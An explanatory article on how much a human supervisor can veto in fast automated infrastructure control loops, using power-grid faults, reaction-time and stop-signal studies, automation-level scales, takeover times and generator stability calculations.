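# What a human overseer can veto in sub-second infrastructure control loops

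## Control loops, vetoes and degrees of human control

Power grids, transport systems and computer networks rely on equipment that takes measurements and acts on them without waiting for a person. Some of it acts in a fraction of a second, as when a circuit breaker opens on a short circuit, a car brakes before its driver has seen the obstacle, or security software cuts a computer off from its network. People still supervise the equipment and are responsible for its results. Their authority over it often takes the form of a veto, which is the power to prevent or stop an action by the machine. How effective a veto is depends on which actions they can forbid and how long they have to do so.

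### A fault on a 230-kilovolt line

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor (a device that carries voltage surges safely to earth) failed on a transmission line in the eastern United States and caused a short circuit. Automatic protection detected the fault and opened the breakers that connect the line to the grid. The voltage dip lasted 42 milliseconds. These details come from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid.

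Many faults on overhead lines disappear by themselves, so this line had automatic reclosing, a control that closes the breakers again after they open to test whether the fault has gone. The control made three attempts at each end of the line. Because the fault was permanent, these attempts produced five more short circuits, each of which the protection cleared correctly. By NERC's timestamps, they came about 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first.

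Some nearby data centres had a scheme that counts voltage disturbances and, typically after three within one minute, moves the site to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 megawatts.

A supervisor in the grid's control room could not have vetoed the first opening of the breakers, which took less time than the blink of an eye, or the first reclosing half a second later. Nobody would have wanted to prevent that opening anyway. There were some 16 seconds before the third dip, enough in principle for an operator who had an alarm, a reason to act on it and a switch that blocked reclosing. The longest pause, 55 seconds, came too late because most of the demand had already left the grid. The control room also had no veto over the data centres' transfers, because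 the customers' own equipment made them. But someone had chosen the three reclosing attempts and the intervals between them long before that evening, and the owner of the line could have changed these settings on any working day. NERC now advises grid companies to consider the loss of such loads when they configure reclosing.

### Loops, windows and safe states

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system measures something, decides, and acts on the result. The line's protection is one loop, its reclosing control is another, and each data centre's dip counter is a third. On that evening, the output of one became the input of the next. Actuation is the moment a decision takes physical or digital effect, such as when the breaker's contacts part or the network stops carrying a computer's traffic.

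People usually work in a slower loop around the fast one. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described an inner loop in which a computer controls the process and an outer loop in which a person supervises the computer. The person plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when something fails and learns from experience. When the inner loop is too fast for a person to intervene in individual actions, planning, instruction and learning are largely unaffected, so much of the human control over fast equipment takes place before or after it acts.

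The decision window, *W* = *e* − *s*, is the time between the first usable signal to a person, at time *s*, and the last moment at which anyone can still stop the action, at time *e*. A person's response time *R* covers noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. The person can use the veto only if *R* is no greater than *W*. Because the window starts when the person receives the signal, not when the machine takes its first measurement, a better alarm can lengthen the window without slowing the machine.

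For the first breaker opening, *W* was under 42 milliseconds and probably zero, because a control room usually learns of such a fault only after the breaker has opened. For the reclosing that caused the third dip, *W* was at most 15.9 seconds. NERC reports that the operators had not anticipated the loss of load, so they would have had to use part of that time to work out why one more routine reclosing attempt mattered.

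A safe state is a condition in which people can hold a system without increasing harm. A disconnected power line is in a safe state, and a stopped train usually is too, but an aircraft in flight can reach one only by landing. Where a safe state exists, a supervisor can veto an action before assessing it fully. However, a state that is safe for one party can cause problems for another. The data centres protected their computers by disconnecting from the grid, which raised the grid's frequency and voltage. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to switch out equipment to bring the voltage back to normal.

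A larger case followed on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure caused a power line in Northern Virginia to disconnect automatically, and about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid in two waves. The first wave raised the voltage, which set off the second. PJM, the regional grid operator, needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit. Six days earlier, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads, but the first part is not due until the end of December 2026. PJM does not expect requirements on which disturbances data centres must tolerate until 2027.

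Air traffic control is an intermediate case. The simulator software used in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* looks for conflicts between aircraft up to 60 seconds ahead. It has two automation settings. The lower one highlights the aircraft and leaves the controller to act, while the higher one resolves the conflict itself.

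| Timescale | Sector | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Power | Protection clears a short circuit (42 ms in July 2024) |
| Below a second | Traffic | A car applies its emergency brakes |
| Below a second to seconds | Cyber | Security software blocks a connection or isolates a computer |
| Seconds | Power | A reclosing control tries the line again (0.5 to 82 s after the fault) |
| About a minute | Traffic | Software predicts a conflict between two aircraft |
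| Minutes | Power | A control room restores the balance of supply and demand (9 min in July 2026) |
| Hours | Cyber | An analyst checks an isolated computer and reconnects it |
| Months | Power | Regulators write new rules for data-centre loads |

The power figures come from real events, and the 60 seconds is a simulator setting. The braking and cyber defence entries are only orders of magnitude, because the times vary by product and configuration.

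### What a veto is, and what it can be aimed at

A machine subject to a human veto acts unless a person stops it, whereas one that needs approval waits until a person gives it. A person can block an action under either arrangement, but when nobody is at the desk, only the machine that needs approval stops.

An override goes further than a veto because the person replaces the machine's action with a different one. This requires more knowledge. For example, a person may see that a computer should stay on the network without knowing what to do about the malware on it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, uses "override" more broadly for any arrangement in which a subordinate proceeds until the supervisor steps in, which includes vetoes.

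Undo reverses an action after the controller has taken it. It can restore a connection but not the hours of service that people lost in the meantime, and it can cause new problems. NERC warns that large loads can disturb the grid again if they all return at once. Shutdown stops all of the controller's decisions, good and bad. An operator who switches off a line's protection to avoid one mistaken trip leaves the line unprotected against the next real fault.

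A veto is nominal if it exists on paper or on a screen but nobody can use it within the decision window. Miller cautioned that, in his own category of override, a supervisor's intervention might come too late and might even make the system unstable. A person who has to discover the control first will also respond late. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control function out of the manual, so pilots had no training in how to switch to manual control.

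A person can aim a veto at five different things:

1. A single action before it happens. An air-traffic controller rejects a course change that the software is about to send, or an analyst cancels a pending account lockout.
2. The continuation of an action. A computer stays isolated, a train's brakes stay on, a reclosing sequence runs for 82 seconds. The person was too late for the beginning but can end the rest.
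3. The armed state of a scheme. Arming means switching an automatic scheme into the state in which it will act by itself if its trigger occurs. An operator can disarm reclosing on a line while crews work near it, without knowing whether a fault will come.
4. A setting or limit. Examples are the number of reclosing attempts, the distance at which a car starts to brake, and the count of voltage dips that sends a data centre to backup power.
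5. The deployment of the controller. An owner declines to install it, or a regulator orders its removal.

Vetoes later in this list generally allow more time but less precision. An engineer who lowers the number of reclosing attempts prevents some harmful ones, but also some that would have restored a healthy line. Different people also tend to hold each veto. The operator on shift may have the first three, while engineers usually control settings, and owners and regulators control deployment. A grid company may therefore be able to veto something that no one in its control room can.

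### In the loop and on the loop

A human-in-the-loop system does nothing until a person approves, while a human-on-the-loop system acts unless a supervising person intervenes. Engineers and lawyers often blur the two, partly because the phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where the person's answers help train the model.

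Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner test, which is to remove the person and see whether the process still produces a decision. If it cannot, the person was in the loop and worked as a gate. If it can, and the person could have changed or stopped the result, the person was on the loop and worked as a switch. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, since each reclosing attempt can be treated either as a single action or as part of a continuing action that spans the whole sequence.

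They also divide the human on the loop by timing. A synchronous supervisor can step in before an individual decision takes effect, however long that takes. An asynchronous supervisor reviews decisions afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. An anticipatory supervisor sets the bounds beforehand. Their example of anticipatory supervision is a car's emergency braking, which is too fast for anyone to correct live, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance. They count this as supervision only if the person can later revise the setting in the light of experience. Otherwise, they treat the choice as part of the design.

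This wide use of "on the loop" can mislead. Baum and Laux themselves accept that only the synchronous supervisor can change an individual decision. Someone who adjusted the braking threshold in spring has a veto over a setting, the fourth item on the list above, but not over the braking that happens in autumn. Calling that person "on the loop" without saying which kind of veto they hold can suggest that they are watching the system as it brakes.

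### Sheridan and Verplank's levels

The best-known scale of human control comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels range from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without reference to anyone. Levels 5 to 7 matter most for vetoes. In the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

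Baum and Laux put the real break in the scale between levels 5 and 6, where the system stops waiting for a human's approval and acts unless a human vetoes it, although the scale presents each level as one more step of the same kind. For fast equipment, the boundary between levels 6 and 7 is just as important, and it can disappear because level 6 does not specify how long the "restricted time" for a veto is. A supervisor has a working veto if the wait is ten minutes, but a wait of 42 milliseconds makes the same design effectively level 7. This omission did little harm in the scale's original setting, where an operator whose mechanical arm is unscrewing a nut on the seabed can normally reach the stop button before much has happened.

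The main criticism is of using levels of automation to predict how operators will behave. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies in 2014 and found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but operators understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that researchers named this pattern the lumberjack effect because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. If the pattern held everywhere, a designer could use the level of automation to predict how well a supervisor would cope in an emergency.

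Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the predicted pattern of effects from more automation holds in complex plants. Only four of the 18 studies included participants other than students, and those four offered little support for the pattern. The two researchers then tested it on licensed nuclear operators, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and that the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. Critics have since faulted the kind of automation the researchers chose and how they assessed awareness, and have suggested that the experiment may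 have been too small to detect the effects. The pattern may still exist in control rooms, but so far there is very little evidence from real crews to support forecasting a crew's behaviour from its level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning grant that the levels may support predictions about simple work.

Several airlines wrote policies around a strict ladder of automation levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single ladder. Shneiderman objects to the ladder's assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and thinks many designs can have high levels of both. He makes an exception for airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which leave no time for human intervention and so need very careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use.

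The scale is still useful for describing authority. Miller points out that the levels record whether the automation must ask, may proceed unless stopped, or need only report, but give little information about its task or the resources it controls. This modest use has kept such scales in regulation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the levels of driving automation published by SAE, the vehicle engineers' standards body, as proof that a scale can be a basis for rules in a safety-critical field. It sorts AI agents with a newer five-step scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which runs from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch. Jamieson and Skraaning note, however, that the 2016 edition of the driving scale leaves out automatic emergency braking, where speed matters most. And if a company describes a protective scheme as level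 6, readers can't tell whether its operators can stop it unless the company also states how long the scheme waits.

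## How long a person needs to stop a machine's action

A supervisor's response time *R* is the sum of the times needed to notice a signal (*n*), understand what the machine is about to do (*u*), decide whether to prevent it (*d*) and move a hand to the control (*m*). The cancel command then takes a further time *c* to reach the equipment, so the veto is usable only if the whole sum fits within the decision window *W*:

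*n* + *u* + *d* + *m* + *c* ≤ *W*

Adding up the stages slightly simplifies the process, because they can overlap, as when an operator reaches for a switch while still thinking. The sum is useful because different kinds of task place demands on different stages, and researchers have timed several of these stages.

### Reacting to an expected signal

People respond fastest when they have nothing to understand or decide. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65, who pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The mean time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting about 18 for delays in the monitor and mouse. Subtracting the time for a finger movement as well gave an estimate of about 131 milliseconds for detecting the bull's eye. The voltage dip of July 2024 lasted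 42 milliseconds, so it ended before a person would have detected a flash that appeared when it began.

The 18 milliseconds are a laboratory value of *c*, and the researchers used a gaming mouse to keep it low. They note that ordinary computer hardware can add up to 100 milliseconds. A cancel command sent over a communications network may take even longer.

People take more than twice as long to react when they must choose between two responses. In a companion study, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,466 people from the same pool of volunteers to press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. Participants took 550 milliseconds on average, 319 more than for the simple reaction. They took about 50 milliseconds longer to respond to letters that shared either colour or shape with the blue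 P than to the orange F, which shared neither.

This is close to the easiest possible veto, because there are only two categories, the person knows the rule in advance, and their fingers are already on the buttons. In 300 milliseconds, an alert person could react to every signal but could not work out which signals require a reaction.

### Stopping a movement that has already begun

An operator who must approve each machine action may see a warning while already pressing "confirm", and then needs to stop their own movement. Psychologists study this kind of stopping with the stop-signal task. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) sets out common methods for the task, agreed on by several dozen researchers. Participants press a left or right key to match an arrow. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal follows the arrow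 after a short delay, and they must try not to press. The software lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, often in steps of 50 milliseconds, until people succeed about half the time.

A successful stop produces no movement to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping takes. They use a model that Logan and Cowan published in 1984, which Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, restate and extend. It treats the trial as a race between a "go" process, which starts with the arrow, and a "stop" process, which starts with the stop signal. If the delay between the two is *D*, the probability that the person presses the key anyway is

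*P*(*D*) = ∫ *f*(*t*) × [1 − *F*(*t* − *D*)] d*t*

with the integral running over all times *t* from zero upwards. Here *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the go process finishing at time *t*, and *F*(*t* − *D*) is the probability that the stop process has finished by then. The formula takes each possible finishing time for the key press, multiplies its likelihood by the chance that the stop comes too late, and adds up the results. A later stop signal raises *P*(*D*), and a slower key press lowers it.

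When people manage to stop about half the time, their average stopping time is roughly the average key-press time minus the average delay before the stop signal. In *Stimulus devaluation induced by action stopping is greater for explicit value representations*, key presses took 467 milliseconds on average and the delay averaged 279, which gives a stopping time of 188. Presses made despite the stop signal averaged only 393 milliseconds, as the race model predicts, because the stop process cancels the slower ones.

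Verbruggen and colleagues recommend a more robust calculation, because a few very slow key presses can distort the average. If a person completes 200 ordinary trials and fails to stop on 45% of stop trials, the researcher subtracts the average delay from the time of the 90th fastest ordinary key press. Both calculations assume that a person can stop a key press until the very end. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, concede that this is unrealistic, but cite evidence that the phase when a press can no longer be stopped is very brief and comes very late.

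A stopping time of 188 milliseconds applies to an operator withdrawing their own approval. Vetoing a machine's action usually takes longer because the person must start a movement. The race still applies, with the machine in place of the go process. If the machine acts at a fixed time *W* after the signal, the probability of a timely veto is the probability that *R* ≤ *W* − *c*.

Two of the model's difficulties also apply to supervising machines. The first is its assumption that go and stop times are independent. On a power grid or computer network, a severe event can make the machine act sooner and also produce more alarms to read, so people may be slowest when they have the least time to act. The second is that the stop process may never start. Verbruggen and colleagues report that people sometimes press the key even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow. If *q* is the probability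 that a supervisor misses the signal, the chance of a veto cannot exceed 1 − *q*, however long the machine waits. A supervisor who misses one alarm in 20 can stop at most 95% of actions.

### Taking back control after watching

Participants in reaction-time experiments expect a signal every second or two, while a supervisor of reliable automation may wait for hours. Driving simulators come somewhat closer to the supervisor's situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers either monitor an automated car or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. The simulated car travelled at 70 mph and prompted drivers at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and those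 reading a newspaper were slower and varied more.

These drivers faced no emergency, so the longest times partly reflect people who saw no reason to hurry. They also had to take over the driving, which is an override and demands more than a veto. But Eriksson and Stanton object to designing for the average driver. The times they found ranged so widely that a car allowing only the average time would leave many drivers unprepared when the automation disengaged. They warn that the seven-second lead time suggested by some studies of emergencies could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in ordinary traffic.

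People may be slow to take over partly because they have been watching rather than acting. Visual Expert, a consultant's website on human factors, attributes slow takeovers partly to poorer awareness of the situation and cites Endsley and Kiris (1995). That experiment automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well also took longer to decide.

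*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested 30 people on a simulated control task and separated the stages a machine can take over. While the machine worked, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) found a similar effect with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots steered along a path and corrected any abnormal reading on five lights and four gauges. Meanwhile, a computer found and identified ground targets, and either fired automatically or left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept control of the weapon, even though this gave them more to do.

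The pilots' automated trials lasted only six minutes, so they are little guide to performance over a night shift. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear crews also did not show the losses expected from such experiments. The laboratory results are a good reason to test a supervisor's takeover time on the real job, but they do not establish what that time is.

Nuclear designers avoid relying on a fast human response. Standards such as ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard for the timing of safety-related operator actions, require them to allow minutes before a safety analysis may count on an operator's action. Any action needed sooner must be automatic. The allowance is deliberately cautious, and a good crew may respond much faster. Under that approach, a grid designer could not have counted on a veto in the 16 seconds before the third voltage dip of July 2024.

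### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any real control room. Suppose that a supervisor's response times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most responses then fall near the middle and a few take much longer, which is broadly the pattern that Visual Expert describes for takeovers. Let the median be 5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5, and ignore *c* for now. The probability of a veto in time is

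*P* = Φ( ln(*W* / 5) / 0.5 )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For a 10-second window, ln(10 / 5) is 0.69, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.39. About 92% of a bell curve lies below that point. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for a supervisor whose median is 30 seconds, perhaps because the situation is unfamiliar.

| Decision window | Chance of a veto, median 5 s | Chance of a veto, median 30 s |
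|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | about 1 in 100 million | effectively zero |
| 1 s | 0.06% | effectively zero |
| 5 s | 50% | 0.02% |
| 10 s | 92% | 1.4% |
| 30 s | 99.98% | 50% |
| 60 s | over 99.99% | 92% |

The chance of responding in time rises from negligible to near certain over a fairly narrow range of time windows, and the supervisor's median response time determines where that range lies. In July 2024, at most 15.9 seconds were available before the reclosing that caused the third dip. A supervisor with a median response time of 5 seconds would have had a 99% chance of responding in time, but one with a median of 30 seconds would have had only about a 10% chance. The longer median is probably more realistic, because the operators had not anticipated the loss of load.

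Any delay in the cancel command reduces the time a person has to respond. If the command takes two seconds, a 10-second window leaves the person eight, and the chance of stopping the action in time falls from 92% to 83%.

The chance of a veto in time also depends on how much response times vary. Doubling the standard deviation of the logarithm to 1 lowers the chance for a 10-second window to 76% and raises the chance for a 0.3-second window from about one in 100 million to about one in 400. That sensitivity is a reason to distrust the extreme figures, and no one has timed enough vetoes to check them. A person who pressed cancel after 0.3 seconds would almost certainly have been guessing.

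The upper end may be too low. With a median of 5 seconds and the original spread, about one response in 1,900 would take 25.7 seconds or more, yet Eriksson and Stanton recorded one that long among 26 drivers. A designer who wants a dependable veto needs data on the slowest responses, which are the hardest to collect.

### A fast veto can still be wrong

These probabilities measure whether a person responds in time, not whether they are right to stop the machine. Speed and accuracy conflict to some extent. In the choice task, slower participants tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was modest (0.32). Participants pressed the wrong button for 6.5% of letters, partly because the software kept speeding up the test until they made mistakes.

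A supervisor with the same error rate would block many good actions. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, ten of them wrong, and the supervisor misjudges 6.5% of both the good and the bad ones. The supervisor would stop about nine of the ten bad actions, but also about 64 good ones. If the good actions clear short circuits or isolate infected computers, the vetoes could do more harm than the machine's mistakes. A supervisor therefore has to be much more accurate when the machine is rarely wrong.

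People can also err by stopping too few of a machine's actions. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay on military command systems, describes automation bias as a tendency to trust a machine's results and disregard information that contradicts them. It uses the term interchangeably with complacency and links it to monotony, fatigue and long periods without important decisions. Automation bias shortens *u* and *d*, because a person who assumes that the machine is right has little to work out. A company's records may therefore show fast response times for a supervisor who contributes almost nothing to the decisions.

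Cowen and Williams prefer "management by consent", in which the person actively approves each action, to "management by exception", in which the person steps in only when something looks wrong. Their preference does not extend to situations with almost no time to respond, in which many protective systems operate.

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than operators can read and sort them. It lengthens *n* because operators have to find the important alarm in a long list, and *u* because they have to work out which alarms are causes and which are consequences. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) reports that staff from four utilities found managing alarms a challenge in simulator sessions at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and that rotating between workstations made it harder.

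Quiet shifts cause the opposite problem, inattention. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review research on how people who monitor automation lose vigilance and how their minds wander. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that supervisors of very reliable systems rarely have to intervene, but that their interventions are critical. Inattention lengthens *n* and raises *q*, the chance of missing the signal altogether. A longer window can compensate for slow noticing but does not help if nobody notices the alarm.

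### What better displays and AI assistance can shorten

Some of these delays may come from badly designed control rooms, and better displays or an AI assistant might reduce them. The improvement would depend on which part of the total delay they shorten.

A clearer alarm shortens *n*. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend conspicuous stop signals for this reason, and because such signals may reduce how often people fail to react, which would lower *q*. An earlier alarm lengthens *W* without making the person faster. This can help a great deal when trouble builds gradually, as when two aircraft converge, but very little when a lightning arrestor fails without warning.

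Better organised information shortens *u*. Fallon suggests uniform terms for alarms and a link from each alarm to a help file, though an operator with ten seconds has no time to open the file. Training can shorten *d* by teaching operators the right response in advance, as airlines do when they drill pilots to follow collision warnings. A dedicated button shortens *m*, and a faster connection shortens *c*. Designers can also lengthen *W* by adding a wait before the machine acts, but this delays the protection.

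AI assistance mainly targets *u* and *d*. Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024), in *Digital Twin + AI*, break a grid operator's work into steps: reading the data, judging whether it is normal, working out the cause, predicting what will happen next, weighing the options, acting and verifying the result. They propose an assistant that would explain abnormal readings, run simulations and recommend a response, but leave the final decision to the operator. Such help could matter a great deal when the window is several seconds or longer. In the worked example, cutting the median time from 10 seconds to 5 would raise the chance of a veto within 10 seconds from 50% to 92%.

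That time is saved only if the operator does not spend it checking the recommendation. An operator who accepts the recommendation unchecked is quicker, but risks automation bias towards a second machine. Displaying the evidence next to the recommendation would make checking easier, although reading it also takes time.

When the window is a fraction of a second, even a perfect assistant would not give the operator time to judge the machine's action. Suppose the assistant instantly detected every wrong action and switched on a red light. An alert operator with a finger on the button would take about 213 milliseconds on average to react to the light, leaving 87 milliseconds of a 300-millisecond window for the cancel command. The veto might arrive in time, but the operator would only have confirmed that the light was on, and the assistant could have sent the same command 213 milliseconds earlier.

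## Power protection: breakers, emergency schemes and manual switching

Grid protection works in layers. The fastest disconnects a short circuit in less than a tenth of a second, and in the slowest, operators switch equipment by hand over several minutes. People can veto more at each slower layer, but only if the problem develops slowly enough, which it did not in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

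### From short circuit to open breaker

A short circuit lets current flow from a line to earth or to another wire, often at many times the normal level. A protection relay at each end of the line detects the fault and orders a circuit breaker to open. In a 60-hertz grid, one cycle of the alternating current lasts 16.7 milliseconds, and on a modern high-voltage line the steps take roughly these times:

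| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The relay samples current and voltage until it has enough readings to recognise a fault | 8–17 ms |
| Relay decision | The relay compares the result with its settings | 1–5 ms |
| Trip signal | The relay sends current through the breaker's trip coil | 1–5 ms |
| Breaker opening | The contacts part, and the arc between them goes out when the current next passes through zero | 33–50 ms |

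The whole sequence takes about 45 to 75 milliseconds, although older breakers can be slower. The 42-millisecond dip of July 2024 was therefore a fast clearance. Engineers often simulate longer faults. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a fault lasting six cycles, or 100 milliseconds.

The distance relay, a common type of relay, divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance between itself and the fault. Impedance grows with distance, so a value below the relay's threshold means the fault is on the line it protects. An engineer calculated that threshold long before the fault.

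To stop the trip, someone would have to act before the relay energised the trip coil, some 10 to 25 milliseconds after the fault began. As in July 2024, that is too little time for the control room to make a decision. An operator can end the outage afterwards by closing the breaker, or disarm automatic reclosing in advance. Engineers can change the relay's threshold.

Grid companies accept this because a needless trip does much less harm than a missed or late one, which can destroy equipment and make generators lose step with the rest of the grid. A needless trip puts a healthy line into a safe state, and an operator can often restore it within minutes.

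### Critical clearing time

All the large conventional generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. Each rotor runs ahead of the grid by an angle *δ*, and the electrical power *E* that the generator delivers depends on that angle:

*E* = *T* sin *δ*

Here *T* is the most power the connection can transfer. In steady running, *E* equals the mechanical power *M* from the turbine. A short circuit close to the generator can block all transfer, so *E* drops to zero while the turbine keeps driving the rotor. The rotor speeds up and *δ* grows. The critical clearing time is the longest the fault can last with the generator still able to regain synchronism.

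The rotor's motion follows the swing equation:

(2*H* / *ω*) × d²*δ*/d*t*² = *M* − *E*

*H* is the energy stored in the spinning machine at normal speed divided by the machine's rating, which gives a number of seconds. *ω* is the grid's frequency in radians per second, or 377 at 60 hertz. With *E* at zero, the acceleration is constant and the angle at time *t* is

*δ* = *δ*₀ + *ωMt*² / (4*H*)

where *δ*₀ is the angle before the fault.

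Engineers find the largest safe angle with the equal-area criterion. On a graph of power against angle, the area between *M* and *E* represents energy that the rotor gains or loses. If the breaker opens at angle *δ*₁, the rotor has gained *M*(*δ*₁ − *δ*₀). The grid then draws more power than the turbine supplies, which slows the rotor, but only until the angle reaches π − *δ*₀. Beyond that point *E* is again smaller than *M*, and the rotor speeds up for good. In the limiting case, the braking area just equals the accelerating area:

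*M*(*δ*₁ − *δ*₀) = ∫ (*T* sin *δ* − *M*) d*δ*

with the integral running from *δ*₁ to π − *δ*₀. Solving it gives

cos *δ*₁ = (*M* / *T*)(π − 2*δ*₀) − cos *δ*₀

Take a generator with *H* = 5 seconds, *M* = 0.8 and *T* = 2.0 both before and after the fault, where the powers are fractions of the machine's rating ("per unit"). The starting angle has a sine of 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4, so *δ*₀ is 0.412 radians, or 23.6 degrees. The formula gives cos *δ*₁ = 0.4 × 2.319 − 0.917 = 0.011, and *δ*₁ is 1.560 radians, or 89.4 degrees. The rotor may therefore advance by 1.148 radians during the fault, which takes

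*t* = √(4*H*(*δ*₁ − *δ*₀) / (*ωM*)) = √(4 × 5 × 1.148 / (377 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.28 seconds

Less favourable conditions shorten this time. If opening the breakers removes a line the generator needed and *T* falls to 1.5, the limit is 0.24 seconds. At full output (*M* = 1.0, with *T* still 2.0) it is 0.21 seconds, and halving the inertia alone reduces it to just under 0.20. The calculation gives the right order of magnitude, but planners use detailed simulations for real decisions because it treats the rest of the grid as immovable and ignores the generator's own voltage control.

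Suppose a person had to press a button to open the breaker when a light flashed. The relay takes up to 17 milliseconds to detect the fault, an alert person about 213 to press the button, and the breaker up to 50 to open. The total is 280 milliseconds, slightly more than the limit.

Adding a pause for a veto would fail for a related reason. In the worked case, normal clearing leaves about 200 milliseconds to spare, but backup protection already needs most of that. If a breaker sticks, another relay has to wait long enough to confirm the failure and then open the neighbouring breakers, which can bring the total to 0.2 seconds or more.

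### Load shedding, generation control and manual switching

Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when generation falls far short of demand. A shortage slows the generators, which lowers the grid's frequency. Speed governors on the generators raise output within seconds, but a large shortage can lower the frequency too fast for them to stop it. Relays in substations then cut off blocks of customers in stages. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, the main stages lie between 49 and 48 hertz, and each relay acts within a fraction of a second.

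No operator can review a stage of automatic load shedding before it happens, but operators control how long it continues because they decide when to reconnect customers. Engineers choose the thresholds and which customers to disconnect, but European law requires the scheme, so lawmakers, not the grid company, decide whether to deploy it. Remedial action schemes, which take planned steps such as shedding generation when a defined condition occurs, can be just as fast, though operators may be able to arm and disarm them. If the frequency falls slowly enough, operators can also shed load manually, as they did in Texas in February 2021.

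To set a scheme well, people need to know what it will do. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, finds that load shedding has underdelivered in major events over the past five years. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the study. One explanation is that local solar and other small generators have changed how much load each relay disconnects. Many grid operators once checked the amount of load available for shedding only every year or so, but some now display it in their control rooms.

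Automatic generation control works more slowly. A computer in the control centre measures the frequency and the power exchanged with neighbouring grids every few seconds, then sends new targets to selected power plants. It works from the area control error:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *β* × (actual frequency − normal frequency)

The factor *β* is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each hertz of deviation. If exports are 100 megawatts below schedule, the frequency is 0.02 hertz low and *β* is 5,000 megawatts per hertz, the error is −100 − 100 = −200 megawatts. The computer signals the plants to produce 200 megawatts more, usually spread over several minutes.

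An operator rarely has a reason to judge a single one of these signals, because another follows a few seconds later. The useful veto is to stop further signals. An operator who sees the computer adjusting a plant in the wrong direction can take that plant off automatic control, or suspend the whole program and telephone instructions to the plants. The governors keep responding during a suspension, so it is reasonably safe for a short time.

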